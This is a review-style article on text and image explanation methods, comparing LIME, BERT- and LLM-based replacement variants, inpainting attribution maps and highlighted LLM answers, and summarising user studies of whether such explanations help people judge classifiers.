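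| Alteration | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted (LOO-empty) | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One word replaced using BERT (IM) | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Many words deleted (LIME) | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Deleting one word lowers accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and replacing it with BERT's prediction instead reduces that loss by at most 1.3 points. Some of the loss is legitimate, since deleting "not" from a review should change its label. LIME deletes many words at once, which does much more harm. On MultiRC, its deletions lower accuracy from 69% to about 51%, close to chance for two labels.

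Accuracy doesn't capture small changes in a classifier's confidence, because it changes only when the predicted label does. Replacing the comma in Kim and colleagues' example lowered the classifier's confidence but left the label positive, which would distort the comma's score without affecting accuracy. Judging by the table, single deletions probably don't confuse a classifier badly, but they could still cause smaller errors of the kind that worried Kim and colleagues.

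### LIME with BERT's replacements

If natural text helps more when more words are missing, BERT should be more useful to LIME. In this experiment, LIME ran the classifier on 1,000 copies of each text with random words deleted. It then fitted its linear model, giving more weight to copies that resembled the original, and scored each word by its coefficient.

LIME-BERT, Pham and colleagues' version of LIME, fills the gaps with BERT's most likely words before running the classifier. Averaging over several candidates per gap would have been too slow. They add that the top candidate has most of the probability anyway, at least 0.81. But that figure comes only from single-word gaps that BERT filled correctly, so it is weak evidence about texts with half the words missing.

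They compared the two versions on SST-2 with the retraining tests, ROAR and ROAR-BERT. The table gives the new classifiers' average accuracy, where lower is better, and repeats the LOO-empty results from the earlier comparison with IM.

| Test | Words removed | LIME | LIME-BERT | LOO-empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 10% | 75.51 | 73.99 | 74.59 |
| ROAR | 20% | 75.30 | 72.22 | 68.94 |
| ROAR | 30% | 77.45 | 70.82 | 67.89 |
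| ROAR-BERT | 10% | 78.14 | 74.13 | 76.79 |
| ROAR-BERT | 20% | 73.44 | 70.44 | 71.95 |
| ROAR-BERT | 30% | 70.57 | 70.48 | 67.62 |

LIME-BERT does better than LIME in all six comparisons, and in three more where the replacements came from a BERT with extra training on film reviews. In eight of the nine, the gap is at least twice the standard deviation among the retrained classifiers. This is much stronger evidence than there was for any difference between IM and LOO-empty.

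The largest gap, 70.82 against 77.45, probably overstates the improvement, because part of it seems to come from an odd result for plain LIME. Under ROAR, LIME's accuracy is higher with 30% of the words removed than with 10%, although removing more informative words should make the task harder. LIME-BERT beats LOO-empty in only three of the six comparisons, so BERT's replacements bring LIME up to roughly the level of simple deletion, which needs about 20 runs of the classifier for a typical review instead of LIME's 1,000.

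On SST, however, LIME matched human highlights slightly better than LIME-BERT, with an F1 of 0.5677 compared with 0.5573. This difference of 0.01 means little, because people highlighted 37% of the words and a method that highlighted every word would score about 0.54. Replacing BERT with the version trained on film reviews made almost no difference (0.5566).

Both results can be right, because agreement with people measures plausibility, while ROAR measures how useful the highlighted words are to a newly trained classifier. ROAR is therefore partly a test of whether an explanation is true to the data, in Chen and colleagues' sense. LIME-BERT may be better at finding words that carry information about sentiment without being better at finding the words the original classifier relied on.

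Pham and colleagues suggest that IM might work better on phrases than on single words. The formula gives some support for this, because a lower p leaves more room for the classifier's behaviour to affect the score. BERT can easily guess "hot", "air" or "balloons" from the other two words, but it would be much less certain of all three if they were missing together, so p would be lower. Zintgraf and colleagues had similarly removed patches of neighbouring pixels from images, because they expected the loss of a single pixel to have little effect on a network.

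### Replacements that aim for a label

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces BERT with a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments. The model writes 20 altered copies of each text, keeping some words and filling in the others. It is instructed to preserve the classifier's predicted label in half of the copies and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. In the second half, the masked words are ones that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the instructions forbid synonyms, so "great" may replace "terrible" but "poor" may not.

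They tested the method on 150 texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, 50 each from SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatical or not). They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a word in a human rationale (the words people marked as justifying the label) scores higher than a word outside it. Random scores would give 0.5. They also compared the method with integrated gradients.

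| Dataset | LIME | Integrated gradients | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.510 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| HateXplain | 0.336 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| CoLA | 0.255 | 0.540 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores 34% higher than LIME on SST-2, 87% higher on HateXplain and 135% higher on CoLA. But LIME does no better than chance on SST-2 and far worse than chance on the other two. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Results so far below chance make the percentages hard to interpret, and may indicate a problem in how the experiment used LIME. The comparison with integrated gradients is more informative, but LIME-LLM's lead on SST-2 is only 0.016, measured on 50 sentences.

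More seriously, LIME-LLM's scores may partly reflect which words the language model rates as important. The classifier labels every copy, so a word it ignores should get a low score if the copies vary enough. But the language model chooses the replacements and, in the steered copies, targets words that look important. With only 20 copies for a sentence of about 20 words, the linear model has little data to correct for those choices. If the classifier relied on something unexpected, such as a director's name, the copies might never test it properly.

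One of Mihaila and colleagues' own checks supports this concern. When they used GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, with the same classifier and reviews, the ROC-AUC on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578, so the explanations depend on the language model as well as on the classifier.

Human rationales can't show whether this dependence is harmful. A capable language model can predict well which words people would mark, so relying on its predictions would raise agreement with people even if the explanation became less faithful. Mihaila and colleagues also tuned their instructions for SST-2 and CoLA on rationales that Claude had written. For the test rationales in those two datasets, they report in the main text that two people labelled the words independently, but in an appendix that two people verified rationales from a language model. If the appendix is right, the test rationales may favour LIME-LLM.

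A more direct test would be to train a classifier to rely on an arbitrary word planted in its training data and then check whether LIME-LLM gives that word a high score.

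## Nguyen's wider doubts about explanations, 2020 to 2026

The retest of IM is one of a series of studies in which Anh Nguyen, mostly with students at Auburn University in Alabama, tested whether explanation methods work. The first studies were about image classifiers, for which an attribution map scores every pixel and is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. In later studies, the group also measured whether people make better decisions when they see an explanation.

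### Maps that change with the settings

Most attribution methods have settings the user must choose, such as the number of random samples or the size of the region to hide. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much these choices matter. They ran seven methods on 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and varied one setting at a time.

Changing only the random seed, which determines the regions LIME hides, changed its map. Another method slides a grey square across the image and records how far the classifier's output falls, much as leave-one-out does with words. On a picture of a large tennis ball, squares up to a third of the ball's width produced a blank map because the classifier still recognized the ball. Leave-one-out fails in the same way when several words support the label. On a picture of a small ball, large squares marked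 an area bigger than the ball.

Averaging maps over many noisy copies of the image is a popular way to make them look cleaner. It also made one classifier's maps up to 1.4 times as similar to a different classifier's, so a cleaner map may reveal less about the classifier it is meant to explain.

Papers usually report average scores, which hide much of this variation, but a user sees only one map. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed stability as a further test of attribution methods. Stability can't replace the other tests, because a method that always returned the same map would pass. IM needs a probability cut-off and a model to supply the replacements, while deleting a word involves no such settings.

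### Filling image regions with plausible content

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tried the visual counterpart of IM in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, published in 2020. They replaced part of an image using an inpainter, a network that fills a hole with content that matches its surroundings, instead of greying out or blurring that part. They built the inpainter into the sliding square, LIME and MP2. MP2 is their own version of a method that looks for the smallest region that makes the classifier fail when blurred.

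The table compares the original methods with the inpainting versions, and lower scores are better throughout. Localization error is the percentage of images in which the map fails to locate the main object. The Deletion tests used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes.

| Method | Localization error, original | With inpainting | Deletion on ImageNet, original | With inpainting | Deletion on Places365, original | With inpainting |
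|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9 | 38.95 | 0.1996 | 0.1769 | 0.2560 | 0.1944 |
| LIME | 28.05 | 26.55 | 0.1355 | 0.1171 | 0.1919 | 0.1582 |
| MP2 | 24.4 | 24.03 | 0.1530 | 0.1311 | 0.1980 | 0.1871 |

So realistic filling did help with images, though the gain in localization was tiny for MP2, and LIME did not improve on a third metric. The Deletion results are the most convincing. Deletion greys out pixels, as the original sliding-square and LIME methods do, so the metric bias described in *Double Trouble* should have favoured the originals. The inpainting versions still scored better in every comparison, whereas IM came last under Deletion on film reviews.

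One likely reason is that grey patches do far more damage to an image than a missing word does to a sentence. For one photograph of a freight car, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.832, but only 0.003 after LIME greyed out pieces of the background, even though the car was still visible. Across 200 images, the classifier gave about a fifth of LIME's altered copies one of just three labels, including "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". This fits the LIME-BERT result, where plausible replacements helped once many words were missing.

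Like BERT, the inpainter can restore what it is meant to remove. When the square covered part of the freight car, the inpainter drew that part back in.

### Do attribution maps help people?

Giang Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps help people spot a classifier's mistakes. Giang Nguyen was then at KAIST in South Korea, and Anh Nguyen was the last author. They recruited 320 lay users, each of whom judged whether the classifier's label was right for 30 images. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Most also saw one of four aids:

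- a GradCAM map, which uses the network's gradients;
- an Extremal Perturbation (EP) map, which marks the pixels that best support the label;
- a salient-object map, which a separate network produces without any information about the classifier;
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label, known as nearest neighbours.

A third of the images had correct labels and a third had ordinary errors. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements on ImageNet and on Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

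| Aid | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| GradCAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| EP | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours were significantly better than GradCAM and salient-object maps, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. On dogs, people did significantly worse with EP or nearest neighbours than with the confidence score alone. They also did about one point worse with GradCAM, but that difference was not significant, so of the two attribution methods, only EP was clearly harmful on this mix of images. Giang Nguyen and colleagues point out that the maps often marked a broad area of the dog's body and the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one.

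These averages depend heavily on the mix of images. Most explanations made users more likely to agree with the classifier. On unaltered dog photographs, users accepted 67% of labels when shown only the confidence score and 73% with EP or nearest neighbours. Agreeing more often lowers users' accuracy when two thirds of the labels are wrong, as in this study, but can raise it when most are right.

Giang Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps did 6 to 8 points better than an automatic rule that accepts any label above a set confidence, and people with only the confidence score did 4 points better than the rule. The heatmaps that helped included salient-object maps, which contain no information about the classifier. Some of the benefit may therefore come from pointing at the object, which a heatmap can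 do without being faithful to the classifier.

On dogs, the automatic rule was right 81.14% of the time, and people did worse whether they saw heatmaps or only the confidence score. The paper's results by difficulty imply that GradCAM users were still roughly 2.5 to 4 points more accurate than people with only the score. The main problem was that lay users couldn't tell the breeds apart. Nearest neighbours did best, at 82.88%.

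A smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers had a similar result. The six who saw nearest neighbours were right 76.67% of the time, compared with 68.00% for the five who saw GradCAM. The difference is suggestive, but a simple test on the totals gives a p-value of about 0.08, even treating every answer as independent.

The study also compared people's accuracy with three automatic metrics that measure how well a heatmap matches a human-drawn box around the object. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. These metrics are similar to measuring how well a text explanation agrees with human highlights, so the result is a reason for caution about using plausibility to predict usefulness. The study did not include the Deletion metric.

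### When maps do help

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did include it, in a larger study that tested whether 1,150 participants could learn to predict a classifier's outputs. Participants studied a few images with the classifier's labels, with or without attribution maps, and then predicted its labels for new images without maps.

The maps were useful in two of three tasks. In the first, the classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. By the last session, people who had seen GradCAM maps correctly predicted its labels 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. Maps from the sliding-square method also helped significantly. In the second task, three other methods helped people predict how a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families. In the third, where the classifier often confused kit foxes with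 red foxes, none of the six methods helped.

Methods that did well on Deletion were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. The pattern is rough, with only six methods per task, but it extends the doubts about automatic metrics to Deletion, the metric at the centre of the IM dispute. Colin and colleagues think maps fail when the marked regions look alike in both classes, because a map shows people where to look without showing what to look for. Their explanation also fits the trouble with dog breeds.

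### Word highlights and word order

A highlighted word is more specific than a highlighted patch of fur, but it still doesn't show how the classifier combines words. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020), by the same four researchers as *Double Trouble*, studied whether text classifiers use word order at all. The researchers took examples that BERT and two related models had classified correctly, shuffled the words of one sentence in each, and ran the classifiers again.

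On five of six two-label tasks, 75% to 90% of the predictions stayed the same, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for film reviews was 84%. On the sixth task, CoLA, which involves judging grammar, accuracy fell to 51%. In another task, the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. When the researchers changed a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", the classifier still judged that the passage answered it, with a confidence of 0.99, and "manage" and "missions" remained about as important as before.

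They also computed LIME scores before and after shuffling. On four tasks the average size of a word's score changed by 0.008, compared with 0.036 on CoLA. This evidence is limited because they used only examples whose predictions had not changed in five shuffles, and because an average can stay the same while individual scores change.

Still, the study shows how readers can misunderstand an accurate attribution map. Someone who sees "manage" and "missions" highlighted may assume that the classifier understood who managed what, when it may only have matched words between the question and the passage. The results also help explain why deleting one word has so little effect, because a classifier that tolerates shuffled words should also tolerate a missing one.

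### Highlights in language models' answers

Large language models can write highlighted explanations themselves. In *HoT* (2025), Tin Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, with Anh Nguyen as senior author, prompted models to repeat the question with tags around its key facts, then answer step by step with matching tags. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights. To write the first examples, the researchers borrowed the idea behind leave-one-out and tagged a phrase if the question could not be answered without it.

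Highlighting improved the models' accuracy by 2 to 3 points on average in most groups of tasks. The gain was about 9 points on puzzles and modified maths problems. (The paper gives 11.38, but one model's baseline average is wrong in its table.)

The effect on readers was mixed. In a test, 63 students each judged ten answers, with a limit of two minutes per answer. One group saw answers with highlights, and the other saw the same kind of answers without them.

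| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Correct judgements when the model was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Correct judgements when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Highlights made readers faster, but the share of wrong answers they failed to catch rose from 28% to 45%. In one case, the model counted only two of the three field goals in the passage and left the third unhighlighted, and readers accepted the answer.

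The harm is also better established than the benefit. If the reported spreads are across users and the groups were about equal in size, the 17-point loss is statistically significant but the 6-point gain is not. The scoring may have exaggerated both differences. The researchers counted running out of time as a verdict of "incorrect", which is right only when the model is wrong, and readers without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often.

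Tin Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve readers' overall accuracy by 3.33 points on ordinary datasets, where models are usually right. Their formula shows no benefit if the model is right less than about 75% of the time. It counts accepting a wrong answer as no worse than rejecting a right one, which would be a poor assumption in medicine. They warn of "a false sense of reliability" in medicine, law and finance, and recommend independent checks.

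### Nguyen's own position

Despite these doubts, Anh Nguyen has not rejected explanation. In *Trustworthy and explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2023 talk at the University of Central Florida, Nguyen named three research questions: how to build AI systems that hold up in new situations, how to make people and AI as accurate as possible together, and how to build systems whose decisions can be "understood and debugged by humans". The last two take useful explanations as a goal. The 2021 study likewise calls only for researchers to test their methods on the tasks people would use them for and to reconsider the automatic metrics.

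His group has also proposed alternatives to attribution maps, including nearest neighbours, although these misled people on the mixed set of dog images. Giang Nguyen, whose thesis Anh Nguyen supervised, argues in that thesis, *Transforming the black-box decision-making of AI models into explain-then-answer processes* (2025), for models that produce the explanation before the answer. Tin Nguyen lists a 2024 paper with Pham, Bui, Anh Nguyen and others on image classifiers with an "explainable, editable language bottleneck", meaning that the classifier works through written descriptions of an object's parts. A user can test the explanation by editing a description and checking whether the label changes as expected.
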